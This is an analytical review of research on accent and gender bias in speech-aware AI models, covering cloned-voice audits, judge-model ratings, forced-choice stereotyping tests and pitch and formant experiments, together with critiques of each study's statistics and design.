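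In the forced pairs, the judge compared two answers from the same model to the same question, asked by two voices of the same gender with different accents. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Answers to Eastern European speech lost more often than they won against answers to every other accent. When the judge compared the same pairs for respectfulness, 88% ended in ties, so the models were about equally polite to everyone.

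The p-value of 0.007 overstates this evidence. Judging by their number, the pairs covered only three of the eight situations, which the researchers had chosen because they showed the most, a medium amount and the least bias in the ratings. Each answer to an Eastern European voice also took part in five comparisons, so one poor answer could lose five times, and the test treated those losses as independent. The researchers also singled out the Eastern European accent because it had done worst of the six. Correcting for that choice alone raises the p-value to about 0.04.

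When the judge chose from all six answers at once, it picked the Eastern European one as worst 52 times and the Chinese one 45 times. An even split would have been about 40 each.

The human raters were 18 people recruited online. The researchers used the raters' choices to calculate a score for each accent: 0.249 for Indian, 0.202 for American, 0.157 for Latin American, 0.152 for southern British, 0.126 for Chinese and 0.114 for Eastern European. These scores imply that a rater would choose an answer to an American voice over one to an Eastern European voice 64% of the time. The raters liked the answers to the Indian voices best, so they did not simply prefer answers to native speakers of British or American English.

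Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive than the judge to these differences. That is plausible, because their results mostly went in the same direction. In 44 sets that both evaluated, people and the judge agreed on the worst answer 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the statistical test on the human judgments treated the 420 sets as independent, even though each person judged about 23 of them.

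The judge gave 879 answers a low score of 1 or 2, and its explanations usually described the advice as generic. Only 5% of these answers were garbled, incoherent or otherwise plainly wrong. Their median length was 269 characters, about half that of the answers scoring 4 or 5. All but four came from OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio, so Qwen3-Omni rarely gave such answers, whatever the speaker's accent.

### Two Eastern European speakers

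Answers to the cloned voice of the Eastern European woman had an average helpfulness score of 3.15, the lowest of the twelve voices. Answers to the southern British woman's voice had the highest, 3.62. The judge gave low scores to 41.7% of the answers to the Eastern European voice and 25.0% of those to the southern British voice, a difference of 40 answers out of 240.

The Eastern European man's voice scored about 3.53, which is close to the top and 0.38 points higher than the woman's. The next largest gap between two voices with the same accent was 0.18. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues interpret the larger gap as an intersectional effect, meaning that accent and gender combine to produce a disadvantage that neither would produce alone. Research on people gives some reason to expect such an effect, since women with foreign accents can face more doubt about their competence than either women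 in general or men with the same accents.

But the study included only one Eastern European woman, so the models may have reacted to something about her voice other than accent, or to a flaw in MegaTTS3's copy of it. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effects of accent, perceived gender, individual speaker and synthesis. The forced pairs are slightly better evidence of an accent effect, because the woman's voice and the man's did about equally badly there. Hers won 29.3% of its comparisons, and the overall figures imply that his won about 34%.

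### A shorter answer that stays on topic

The April companion paper seems to contradict the ratings. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used only the 480 fluent recordings and no judge. They measured topic alignment, or how similar each answer was to its question. LFM2-Audio's answers stayed closer to the question for the Eastern European woman's voice, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.65 for the man's, the largest difference between a man and a woman in the study.

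Both results could be right. Suppose someone asks how to find out whether a flat is still free. "Contact the landlord and ask whether the flat is still free" closely matches the question but gives almost no information. A longer answer about deposits, references and viewings would be more useful but match the question less closely. LFM2-Audio's answers to the woman's voice were on average 18 words shorter than those to the man's, so they may have been more relevant but less informative. Alternatively, the judge may simply favour long answers.

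The two figures also cover different models. The helpfulness score of 3.15 is an average over all three, while the alignment scores come from LFM2-Audio alone. In OmniVinci, men's voices scored slightly higher on alignment than women's in five of the six accents. LFM2-Audio also made many recognition errors on Eastern European speech, and it may have made more of them with the man's voice, but neither paper gives separate error rates for the two voices.

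The evidence that the models answered the Eastern European male and female voices differently is stronger than the evidence about which voice got worse service. An auditor who used only topic alignment might have reported that LFM2-Audio disadvantages Eastern European men, while one who used only the ratings would have been concerned about Eastern European women.

The April paper has null results too. The share of answers with alignment low enough to count as low quality ranged from 15% to 33% across voices and models, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 40 answers per voice from each model, chance alone would produce a spread about that wide.

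### Accents the models could not name

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also asked the models to identify the speaker's accent from the six options. The models answered "mainstream American" for 171 of 180 clips, or 95%. They never identified a Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American accent, and they identified an Indian accent only twice in 30 attempts and a southern British accent three times. The figures for each model imply that all five of these correct answers came from Qwen3-Omni.

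One possible explanation is that the models respond to accents they cannot name. Another is that the cloned accents were too weak to identify reliably. If so, the lack of an overall accent effect would be little evidence of how the models treat real speakers, and the differences that did appear might have come from other qualities of the voices.

A listening test could help to decide between them, but neither paper reports one. The researchers checked the recordings with a program that predicts how natural speech sounds and with Whisper, a speech recogniser. A weakened accent could pass both checks. Whisper's results give some reason to suspect that the accents were weakened, because its error rate was similar for all of them, between 10.8% and 11.5%. On real speech, the most accurate recogniser that Ginjala and colleagues tested made about a third more errors on Indian accents than on American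 ones.

Models are also bad at naming accents even when the accents are real. In *PRiSM*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two models to identify speakers' language backgrounds from original EdAcc recordings, the collection that supplied the twelve cloned voices. On the F1 score, which is 100 when every speaker is labelled correctly, Qwen3-Omni scored 18.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7, compared with 6.3 for random guessing. Gemini often confused one foreign accent with another. For example, it labelled about a quarter of the speakers with Slavic or Balkan accents as speakers of a Romance language such as Spanish.

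Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, did check their accents with listeners. They had five synthetic voices, with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents, read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Five listeners chose the right accent in 19 of 25 judgments. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent at most once in 15 attempts for each voice, and usually chose the country in the passage instead. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did much better with some voices, getting the Indian accent right 13 times out of 15, but it never recognised the Mandarin one. A model's failure to name an accent is therefore poor evidence that the accent was weak, though these passages, unlike the questions about renting, were designed to mislead.

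LFM2-Audio did no better than chance at naming a speaker's accent or gender, yet the helpfulness of its answers varied by 0.59 points with accent, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. It did best with southern British voices, which it also transcribed with the fewest errors. Trouble recognising the words could explain much of this variation without any stereotype about the speaker.

### Why the speaker is the unit of replication

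The 240 answers to the Eastern European woman's voice give a good idea of how the models respond to that voice, but they are much weaker evidence about other Eastern European women. Similarly, measuring one Dutch man 240 times would establish his height very precisely but not the average height of Dutch men. To learn about a group, an auditor has to sample more of its members, so the unit of replication is the speaker.

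Suppose that people with the same accent and gender differ in how helpful an answer they get, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Suppose also that answers to one speaker vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 1.0. If each of two groups has *k* speakers and *n* answers, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

standard error = √(2 × (0.3²/*k* + 1.0²/*n*)).

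With 240 answers per group, the result depends heavily on how many people asked the questions:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor treats all 240 answers as independent | √(2 × 1/240) | 0.09 |
| One speaker asks all 240 questions | √(2 × (0.09 + 1/240)) | 0.43 |
| Twenty speakers ask 12 questions each | √(2 × (0.09/20 + 1/240)) | 0.13 |

The gap between the southern British and Eastern European women's voices was 0.47 points. If the answers are independent, that is five standard errors, which would be very strong evidence of a difference between the groups. With only one speaker per group, the gap is about one standard error after allowing for differences between individual speakers. Asking each voice a million questions would reduce the standard error only from 0.43 to 0.42. Using twenty speakers per group would reduce it to 0.13 without requiring more answers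 in total.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody can estimate the true value from groups of one speaker. The actual scores suggest that 0.3 is too high for this test. Twelve numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution usually span about 3.3 standard deviations, so if accent and gender had no effect, voices whose average scores had a standard deviation of just 0.14 would typically span 0.47 points, the range that the study found. The gap between the two women would then be 2.3 standard errors, which normally counts as significant. But it is the widest of the 66 gaps between pairs of voices, and we should expect the widest to be about that large by chance.

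The human raters' result has the same problem. Its very low p-value shows that the raters preferred one set of answers to another, but not that other Eastern European speakers would get equally poor answers.

A permutation test over speakers accounts for the number of speakers behind an accent result. If accent makes no difference, swapping accent labels between speakers should not matter. The auditor shuffles the labels thousands of times, keeping all the answers to each speaker together, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Four speakers, two with each accent, can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, and each division has a mirror image with an equally large gap. The p-value for a difference between the two accents can therefore never be below one in three, however many questions the four people ask. With 20 speakers per accent, there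 are more than 100 billion divisions.

### 406 people reading one passage

*VIBE* uses this test but differs from the study with twelve cloned voices in almost every other respect. To test accents, it uses recordings of 406 real people from the Speech Accent Archive, all reading the same English paragraph. Their first languages are Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and the groups have equal numbers of men and women. To test gender, it uses recordings of 91 actors, all reading the same twelve sentences with a range of emotions.

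Twelve speech models did five tasks with each recording: suggest hobbies for the speaker, cast them in a television show, profile them as a customer in a luxury shop, write them a short story about an imaginary person, and assess them as a job candidate. Another language model then extracted details such as the character's occupation or the customer's budget. A person who checked 2,280 of these details agreed with 97.2% of them.

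The bias score measures how far the mix of answers differs between groups, from 0 for identical mixes to 100 for mixes with nothing in common. When there are two groups, it is the percentage of answers to one group that would have to change for the mixes to match. These are the average scores for the twelve models, with the number of models that showed a significant difference:

| Task | Gender score | Models with a significant gender difference | Accent score | Models with a significant accent difference |
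|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby suggestions | 14.0 | 12 | 12.3 | 6 |
| Casting | 6.1 | 12 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Luxury shop | 10.6 | 12 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Story | 12.1 | 12 | 9.9 | 6 |
| Job candidate | 1.9 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |

Gender affected the answers of every model in four of the five tasks. The highest score, 46, was for the hobbies suggested by a model called DeSTA, which recommended more cooking and yoga to women and more hiking and martial arts to men. By *VIBE*'s own formula, the two groups' answers would still have 54% in common, although the paper describes a score this high as meaning that they barely overlap.

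The accent results are weaker than the averages suggest. The 406 speakers each supplied one recording, and dividing them into six groups leaves about 68 in each. With groups of that size, answers would differ somewhat between groups by chance even if accent had no effect, and any difference raises the score. One version of Google's Gemma scored 16.4 for hobbies, which was not statistically significant, while Step-Audio-2-mini's score of 5.6 was. The casting row therefore does not show that accent matters more than gender in that task. Of the 60 accent tests, 19 were significant, compared with 53 of the 60 gender tests.

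A second collection had far fewer speakers but gave clearer results. In it, 24 people from six language backgrounds each read 400 sentences. Accent had a significant effect in 38 of 60 tests, probably because hundreds of answers per person left much less random variation. Average scores were lower, from 2.0 for job candidates to 8.3 for hobbies. Models with more accent bias in one collection tended to have more in the other (rank correlation 0.76).

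The small effects in the job candidate task are ambiguous. Most models rated nearly every speaker moderately competent and recommended average pay, and four gave the same mix of assessments to all six accent groups. This may be because the recordings gave them little to assess. In the Speech Accent Archive paragraph, the speaker asks someone to call Stella and have her bring a few things from the shop, which is unrelated to a job interview. A model that gives everyone the same assessment on this paragraph might still distinguish by accent between people who describe their work experience.

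A score of about 2 is not necessarily negligible either. It means that roughly 2 in every 100 answers would have to change, and Kline and colleagues also found a racial gap of about 2 percentage points among American employers.

The accent score in *VIBE* cannot show which group got the better answers, and the paper gives examples only for gender. The accent test included no native English speakers, so the score would be zero if all six groups got equally poor advice, even if native speakers would have got better advice. The prompts also invite the models to profile people. A model asked what hobbies a speaker might enjoy practically has to guess from the voice, unlike one asked whether a flat is available.

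Tasks that restrict a model's answers leave less room for differences between accents. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, one of Mistral's Voxtral models answered 78.8% to 80.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, often a larger effect than that of accent.

### Commercial voice models in 2026

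Most of the models in these studies are open and have fewer capabilities than current commercial voice systems. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested two commercial systems in September, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. They generated 24 synthetic voices, six for each of four accents, covering both genders and three age groups. Each voice read 120 short texts in four speaking styles, and the models answered a comprehension question about every text.

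| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models did best with American voices and worst with Mandarin-accented ones, with gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 percentage points. In both models, the error rate was nearly twice as high for the Mandarin-accented voices as for the American ones. A permutation test over voices gave a p-value below 0.001 for each gap. Unlike the test with twelve voices, this study had people check the accent, gender and age of a sample of the recordings, and it used questions with correct answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's idea of helpfulness.

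Its main weakness is that a single speech synthesizer from Google produced all 24 voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that OpenAI's model showed the gap too, so the gap cannot come only from a Google model reacting to Google's synthetic speech. But if the synthesizer pronounces words less clearly in a Mandarin accent, both models would make more errors. Six such voices may also resemble one another more than six people would, in which case the permutation test would overstate how well the result applies to real speakers.

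Accent can also affect whether a voice agent completes a task. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had a simulated customer call three agents about 114 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges. Replacing American voices with voices in various accents lowered the completion rate from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's agent, from 48% to 30% for xAI's and from 45% to 44% for Google's. Agents often failed at the first step because they could not recognize a name or an email address, even when the customer spelled it. These errors matter more in a transaction than in a request for advice, because one wrong letter can block every later step.

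These figures are only indicative, as Ray and colleagues say, because the study used just seven synthetic voices. The results also varied a lot by chance. xAI's agent completed 39% of the tasks when background noise and interruptions were added to the accents, nine percentage points more than with the accents alone, even though noise is unlikely to have helped.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used real voices in *RedVox* and found much smaller accent effects. Volunteers from research institutions, 18 of them for English, recorded harmful requests and stereotyped statements to test whether eight models would comply or agree. For five models, the difference between native and non-native speakers of English was negligible or not statistically significant. It was largest in GPT Realtime 2, which more often gave non-native speakers harmless but irrelevant answers, apparently because it had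 not understood them. Savoldi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work that found strong accent effects in synthetic voices, but warn that they had too few speakers for a firm conclusion. Accent may also have less effect on whether a model helps with a crime than on whether it can process a refund.

### Recorded people or cloned voices

Using recordings of real people avoids doubt about whether the accent survived cloning, but the recordings also differ in ways other than accent. Some of these differences average out as the number of speakers grows, so a few people with colds or unusually deep voices will not matter much among 68. Differences that correlate with accent group do not average out. If the Korean speakers in an archive had learned English more recently than the French speakers, or had used worse microphones, adding more people from the same archive would only measure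 that difference more precisely.

Many archives also contain a limited range of texts. *VIBE* could test 406 people because they had all read the same paragraph, but its main accent results therefore depend on one text, much as its results for Eastern European women depend on one speaker. Results need to be replicated with different texts for the same reason that they need to be replicated with different speakers. The second collection partly addresses this with 24 speakers and 400 sentences. The test with twelve cloned voices used 40 questions but could have used 400, because cloned speech can be generated from any text.

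Auditors who clone voices can use more speakers than this. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues could have cloned 20 people for each combination of accent and gender, where EdAcc had enough speakers, and generated four recordings from each clone instead of 80 from one. With three models, that would still have produced 240 answers per group.

More clones would still share any fault in the software. If MegaTTS3 weakens Eastern European accents, it will probably do so for all 20 speakers, and their agreement would look like strong evidence in a permutation test that the accent makes little difference. Voice conversion preserves accents better, and Taveras and colleagues used it with 72 people, but speakers must first record every question in each accent. Even with only 20 speakers per accent, a dozen questions in six accents would require 1,440 recordings, or 2,880 with 20 men and 20 women per accent.

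## Gender results and what in the voice causes them

Voice conversion can change perceived gender more easily than accent, because gender depends much less on pronunciation. Two of the main cues to gender are pitch and formants, the frequencies at which air in the throat and mouth resonates. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, which lowers their formants for the same vowel. Software can shift the pitch and formants of a man from Leeds into a woman's range without changing the vowel he uses in "bus". An auditor can therefore make male and female versions of each question from one recording, with nearly the same accent in both.

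According to *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), men's and women's voices also differ in speech rate and voice quality (such as how breathy or creaky a voice is), partly because of biology and partly because of learned habits. Melody can differ too. A man converted to a woman's voice keeps his own pace and melody, so a model that treats his two versions alike might still react to the way many women talk. Recordings of real men and women include all these differences, but a gap in how a model treats them can't show which difference caused it.

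### Forced choices between stereotyped terms

Holtermann and colleagues collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech by men and women and manipulated pitch afterwards. Of these, 500 were in five British accents, 470 were by native English speakers in the Speech Accent Archive, and 400 were synthetic. Each recording of a man had a counterpart of similar length in which a woman of similar age said the same words in the same accent.

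The study tested eight models that were current in November 2025. Each model received one recording at a time and chose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were professions in the same field with very different shares of women, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Another twelve were stereotyped adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". With three wordings of each prompt, each model gave 49,320 answers for professions and as many for adjectives.

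The log odds ratio measures how closely the choices follow the stereotypes. Write MM for the number of times men got the male-stereotyped term and MF for the number of times they got the female-stereotyped one. FM and FF are the same counts for women. Then

log odds ratio = ln [(MM × FF) / (MF × FM)].

Suppose a model hears 100 men and 100 women, and chooses "lawyer" for 58 of the men and 42 of the women. The log odds ratio is ln [(58 × 58) / (42 × 42)], or about 0.65. If the model chose "lawyer" equally often for both, the log ratio would be zero, even if it chose "lawyer" for almost everyone.

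| Model | Professions, voice | Professions, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 0.08 | – | 0.08 | – |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Voxtral | 0.03 | – | −0.04 | – |
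| Llama-Omni | 0.02 | – | −0.01 | – |

The first five models showed statistically significant stereotyping in both categories when given voice recordings. But the test treated all answers as independent, and each recording produced 36 answers in each category. If those 36 answers were perfectly correlated, the standard errors would be six times as large. The profession results for the two Gemini models and Qwen2-Audio would still be significant, while those for GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 would not. Some recordings also share a speaker, which adds uncertainty.

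A forced choice shows which answer a model favours when it has to guess, not how it would answer a question about a flat. *VIBE* also found gender differences in more open-ended answers, but in Tam and Chen's surgical cases the differences between male and female voices disappeared when the models had to name the disease first.

Holtermann and colleagues also gave some models two recordings at once, one by a man and one by a woman, and had them write profiles of the speakers and assign roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profiles used "authoritative" and "analytical" far more often for men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" far more often for women. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose who should lead a workshop on a professional topic and who on a domestic one, it made about three stereotypical choices for every counter-stereotypical one. This bias was much stronger than on single recordings. Side-by-side comparison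 also increased bias in the dialect experiments. However, the prompt described the speakers as a young married couple, which may have prompted the model to take gender into account.

### Voices compared with names

The text columns come from a version of the test in which four of the models read the same words, preceded by a common American man's or woman's name. For professions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds ratio was 0.23 with names and 0.63 with voices. If the model chose the two kinds of term equally often overall, the gaps between men and women would be about 6 and 16 percentage points.

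Voices produced more stereotyping than names in seven of the eight comparisons, though the difference for GPT-4o Audio's adjectives was not significant. In the eighth, GPT-4o Audio stereotyped professions more than four times as strongly by name as by voice. Averaged over the four models, voices increased stereotyping by 0.14 for professions and 0.11 for adjectives. The paper's main text swaps these two averages, as its detailed results show.

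Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies discrimination, but their results show only that the voices they tested usually had more effect than the names. Besides gender, a name can suggest a generation or an ethnicity, and a voice can suggest age, mood and confidence. These other cues, rather than speech itself, may explain part of the difference.

### Lowering high-pitched voices

To test whether pitch matters, Holtermann and colleagues sorted the recordings by pitch into eight equal groups. The lowest group ranged from 84 to 104 hertz and the highest from 208 to 515. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-stereotyped profession 49.9% of the time for the lowest group and 68.2% for the highest, a gap of 18.3 points. Nearly all the voices in the lowest group are probably men's and most of those in the highest group women's, so the gap could come from some other difference between men's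 and women's voices rather than pitch.

For the adjective task, the researchers therefore lowered the highest-pitched recordings in steps, from a median of 219 hertz towards 99. As the voices became lower, all eight models chose female-stereotyped adjectives less often, and the decline was roughly steady. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between the highest and lowest groups was 14.5 points at the start (61.2% and 46.7%) and 0.5 points at the best-matching step. The project page by Holtermann and colleagues describes an 18.3-point gap closing to 0.5, but that combines the starting gap for professions with the final gap for adjectives.

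The 0.5 also makes the result look better than it is, because the researchers reported whichever step came closest to the low-pitched group. On average, that step was about 81% of the way down. The gradual change is better evidence than the final match, because choosing the best step could not have produced the gradual change.

But the software lowered every frequency in the recording, so the formants fell along with the pitch. The drop in pitch from 219 to 99 hertz is nearly fourteen semitones, well beyond the nine or so that separate average men's and women's voices. At the full shift, a formant at 950 hertz would drop to about 430, lower than a typical man's for the same vowel. The models may have responded to the lower pitch, the lower formants or the strange sound of the result.

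The researchers noticed that processing a recording altered the models' choices even when the pitch change was too small to hear, so they used recordings with such a change as the baseline. They call the distortions minor, but the detailed results suggest otherwise for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its share of female-stereotyped adjectives for the low-pitched group rose 9 points, from 25.2% with the original recordings to 34.2% in the processed baseline. That rise is larger than the 7.9-point gap between its highest and lowest groups.

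Lowering men's voices by the same number of semitones would be a useful same-group control. If this also reduced the share of female-stereotyped terms, part of the effect would not come from making a woman sound like a man. Raising men's voices would be another useful test, because if distortion alone pushed models towards "logical", raising the pitch would do so too.

### Pitch and formants in translation

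Evidence from speech translation suggests that the formants matter. In English, "I have become a student" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine) for "become". Conti and colleagues studied how models select the gendered form when translating recorded talks into Spanish, French and Italian.

The researchers hid small parts of each recording's spectrogram and measured how the probabilities of the two forms changed. They then checked the result by hiding the parts that had mattered most. Hiding 1% to 20% of these parts reversed the choice of form in 37% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and language.

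The range from 350 to 2,500 hertz was the most influential, rather than the pitch range of 80 to 350 hertz. Influence peaked near the first two formants, and the peaks were at higher frequencies for feminine forms than for masculine ones, just as women's formants are higher than men's. Conti and colleagues conclude that gender information is spread across the spectrum and that changing pitch alone would not neutralise a voice.

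This is compatible with the pitch experiment, which moved the whole spectrum, and doesn't rule out an important role for pitch. A voice at 200 hertz also has energy at multiples such as 400, 600 and 800, so a model can recover some pitch information from the region where the formants lie. Almost every reversal also involved hiding something in the pitch range. An auditor could separate the two cues with four versions of each recording: one unchanged, one with only the pitch lowered, one with only the formants lowered, and one with both lowered.

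Conti and colleagues chose older, specialised translation models because their training data is public, so a current speech model may work differently. When the researchers removed the audio, the most accurate model favoured masculine forms. With audio, it was right for 91% to 94% of masculine terms and 77% to 81% of feminine ones. Hiding its most influential features reversed feminine choices two to three times as often as masculine ones, so the model seems to default to masculine forms and to need evidence from the voice to choose feminine ones.

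### Gender-neutralised voices

A default of this kind is easy to mistake for a reaction to the speaker. *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) used eight synthetic voices, four male and four female, to record 1,151 questions each, for a total of 9,208 recordings. For 449 of the questions, the model had to choose between a male-stereotyped answer and a female-stereotyped one. For example, the choices for a question about a new neighbour were a barbecue and exchanging recipes.

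The researchers tested six versions of LLaMA-Omni, an open speech model, and five significantly favoured the male-stereotyped answers. They then used voice conversion to give the recordings an averaged, gender-ambiguous voice. Two gender classifiers were right at least 99% of the time on the original voices but between 39% and 59% of the time on the converted ones, which is close to guessing.

In the table, the male lean is the share of male-stereotyped answers minus the share of female-stereotyped ones, in percentage points. The overlap is 1 if male and female voices got exactly the same answers.

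| Version | Male lean, original | Male lean, neutralised | Overlap, original | Overlap, neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 38 | 37 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 0.5B | 62 | 64 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 1.5B | 24 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 3B | 4 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 7B | 22 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 14B | 17 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Neutralising the voices left the lean towards male stereotypes almost unchanged, so the speaker's gender can't have caused it. Suppose a model gives the male-stereotyped answer to 70% of men and 70% of women. It leans towards male stereotypes by 40 points, but the voice has no effect, so neutralising it would change nothing. An auditor who tested only women's voices might report, perhaps fairly, that the model ignores women's interests, but this would not be evidence that it treats women differently from men.

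The overlap figures serve as a baseline. Male and female voices got slightly different answers, but so did the same recordings after neutralisation, when their gender no longer differed clearly. The original differences may therefore reflect individual voices rather than gender. The neutralised recordings probably kept some of each speaker's delivery, and a language model might detect gender where two classifiers could not. Neither possibility explains why the lean in the answers stayed the same after neutralisation.

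Choi and colleagues suspect that Whisper, which supplies LLaMA-Omni's encoder, introduces the male lean. They point out that the underlying language models leaned in various directions when given the same questions as text. But Holtermann and colleagues' results make this doubtful. Their Llama-Omni, the 14B version in the table, chose female-stereotyped adjectives for 66% of low-pitched and 70% of high-pitched recordings. An encoder that made all speech seem male should not have produced that result. The lean probably depends at least partly on which answers the model can choose from.

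### Opposite results for the same model families

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *VoiceBBQ* that LLaMA-Omni responded differently to male and female voices. They adapted BBQ, a test in which a model reads a short story about people from different social groups and answers a question that invites a stereotype. Sixteen synthetic American and British voices read the stories aloud, while the questions and answer options remained as text.

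In the published conference version, the speaker's gender significantly affected LLaMA-Omni's answers in three of eleven categories: gender identity, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. On questions that the story answered clearly, its bias score differed by 4.0 points between male and female voices for gender identity and by 5.3 points for socioeconomic status. The speaker's gender had no significant effect on Qwen2-Audio's answers in any category.

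Holtermann and colleagues found the reverse of *VoiceBBQ*, with clear stereotyping in Qwen2-Audio and none in LLaMA-Omni. The two studies used different versions of LLaMA-Omni, built on different language models. Holtermann and colleagues also asked about the speaker, whereas *VoiceBBQ* asks about characters in a story that the speaker is reading. Qwen2-Audio may use the voice only when the question is about the speaker.

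LLaMA-Omni may also have changed its answers more easily because it was less certain of them. It got only 53% to 66% of the clearly answerable questions right, compared with 72% to 95% for Qwen2-Audio. *VoiceBBQ*'s architectural explanation for the contrast between the models is not convincing. It first predicts that LLaMA-Omni's fixed encoder will limit the influence of the voice, then cites the same encoder after the experiment to explain why the influence was strong.

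### Breathy and creaky voices

Voice quality is harder to study with recordings of different people, because the speakers also differ in other ways. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, used voice conversion to make breathy and creaky versions of the same synthetic speakers. They gave each model the first few seconds of a sentence and had it continue in the same voice. This tests how a model continues a speaker's words, not how it would reply to them.

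They tested SpeechGPT, VAE-GSLM and two versions of SpiritLM. A language model that was not told the speaker's gender rated transcripts of the continuations on several qualities, including coherence, how well they kept the emotional tone, and how capable and decisive the speaker seemed. Breathiness and creakiness had no significant effect on any rating. The speaker's gender affected those three ratings in VAE-GSLM, the only model that reproduced different speakers' voices reasonably well.

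Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that gender bias appears once a model is good enough at continuing speech. The evidence is weak because it includes only one such model. In addition, VAE-GSLM produced a continuation only 53% of the time, and the comparison covers only the prompts on which every model succeeded.

The null result for voice quality is also weak, because the models barely preserved voice quality. Their continuations drifted back towards an ordinary voice, especially after women's voices. A model that loses a woman's creaky voice in this way may not have detected it well enough for it to affect the content of its continuation. The researchers cite work linking creaky voice in women to lower perceived competence, and a model that did detect it might respond as people do.

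### Recognising gender and responding to it

Holtermann and colleagues also asked each model to name the speaker's gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 53.5% and Llama-Omni 36%. Models that were right more than 80% of the time stereotyped much more than the others. The researchers conclude that detecting gender drives discrimination, and warn that benchmarks rewarding detection may encourage discrimination.

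The comparison covers only seven models, because GPT-4o Audio refused to guess. These models differ in size and training as well as in detection, and a weak model may choose terms so erratically that no pattern appears. The pitch experiment adds some support, because lowering the pitch of the voices made models less likely to call the speaker female and less likely to choose female-stereotyped terms. But the change in pitch could have caused both effects without one causing the other.

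Asking a model to name a speaker's gender is a poor test of whether it can respond to gender. GPT-4o Audio refused to guess, but it chose female-stereotyped professions for 45.0% of the lowest-pitched recordings and 51.5% of the highest-pitched. Its refusal may still have reduced the bias, since names in text affected its choices much more than voices did.

A model's internal representations can also contain gender information that never appears as a label. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict the speaker's gender from these representations. Models on which the classifiers did better also chose gendered word forms for the speaker more accurately. Some models that combine a speech encoder with a text translator contained little or no gender information. The results support a link between detecting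 gender in a model's representations and the model using it, but in translation that use can make the output more accurate.

The accent results seem to contradict this link, because models that could not name most accents still gave worse answers to speakers with some of them. But the two kinds of harm probably have different requirements. A quality-of-service disparity may not require a model to detect the speaker's group at all, because the model can misrecognise a word in an unfamiliar accent and give a useless answer. Stereotyping by voice requires the model to respond to vocal cues that go with gender, even if it cannot or will not name the speaker's gender. Otherwise it could hardly choose "legal assistant" more often for women than for men saying the same words.

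How well a model detects gender also depends on the topic. When Liu, Mitra and colleagues had voices read passages on neutral topics, Gemini 2.5 Live misidentified the speaker's gender only 3% of the time. When the topic was stereotypical of the other gender, the error rate rose to 20% in English, 55% in Spanish and 50% in Mandarin. In that condition, OpenAI's gpt-audio misidentified every English speaker, while Kimi-Audio made no errors in English or Spanish but did in Mandarin. The study used only one male and one female voice per language, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, a model that detects gender almost perfectly on neutral topics may misidentify a man's gender when he talks about childcare, and a bias test built on such topics could then understate how the model reacts to voices.

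Results on newer models are mixed. In June 2026, Savoldi and colleagues compared how safely eight models responded to men and women, and found significant differences in two: GPT Realtime 2 gave men less safe responses, and Phi-4-multimodal gave women less safe ones. Both effects were small. But complying with harmful requests is different from making forced choices, such as whether a speaker is a lawyer, and the evidence on forced choices still comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

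## Why listeners do not separate voice, accent and words

Researchers test speech models for voice bias by giving every voice the same script and attributing any difference in the answers to the voice. This reasoning is simplest if voice and words are separate, like the name and the work history on a résumé, but human listeners do not separate them. In 1957 Peter Ladefoged and Donald Broadbent played people the sentence "Please say what this word is" in different synthetic voices, followed by a single word. People identified the same recording of that word as "bit" after one voice and as "bet" after another.

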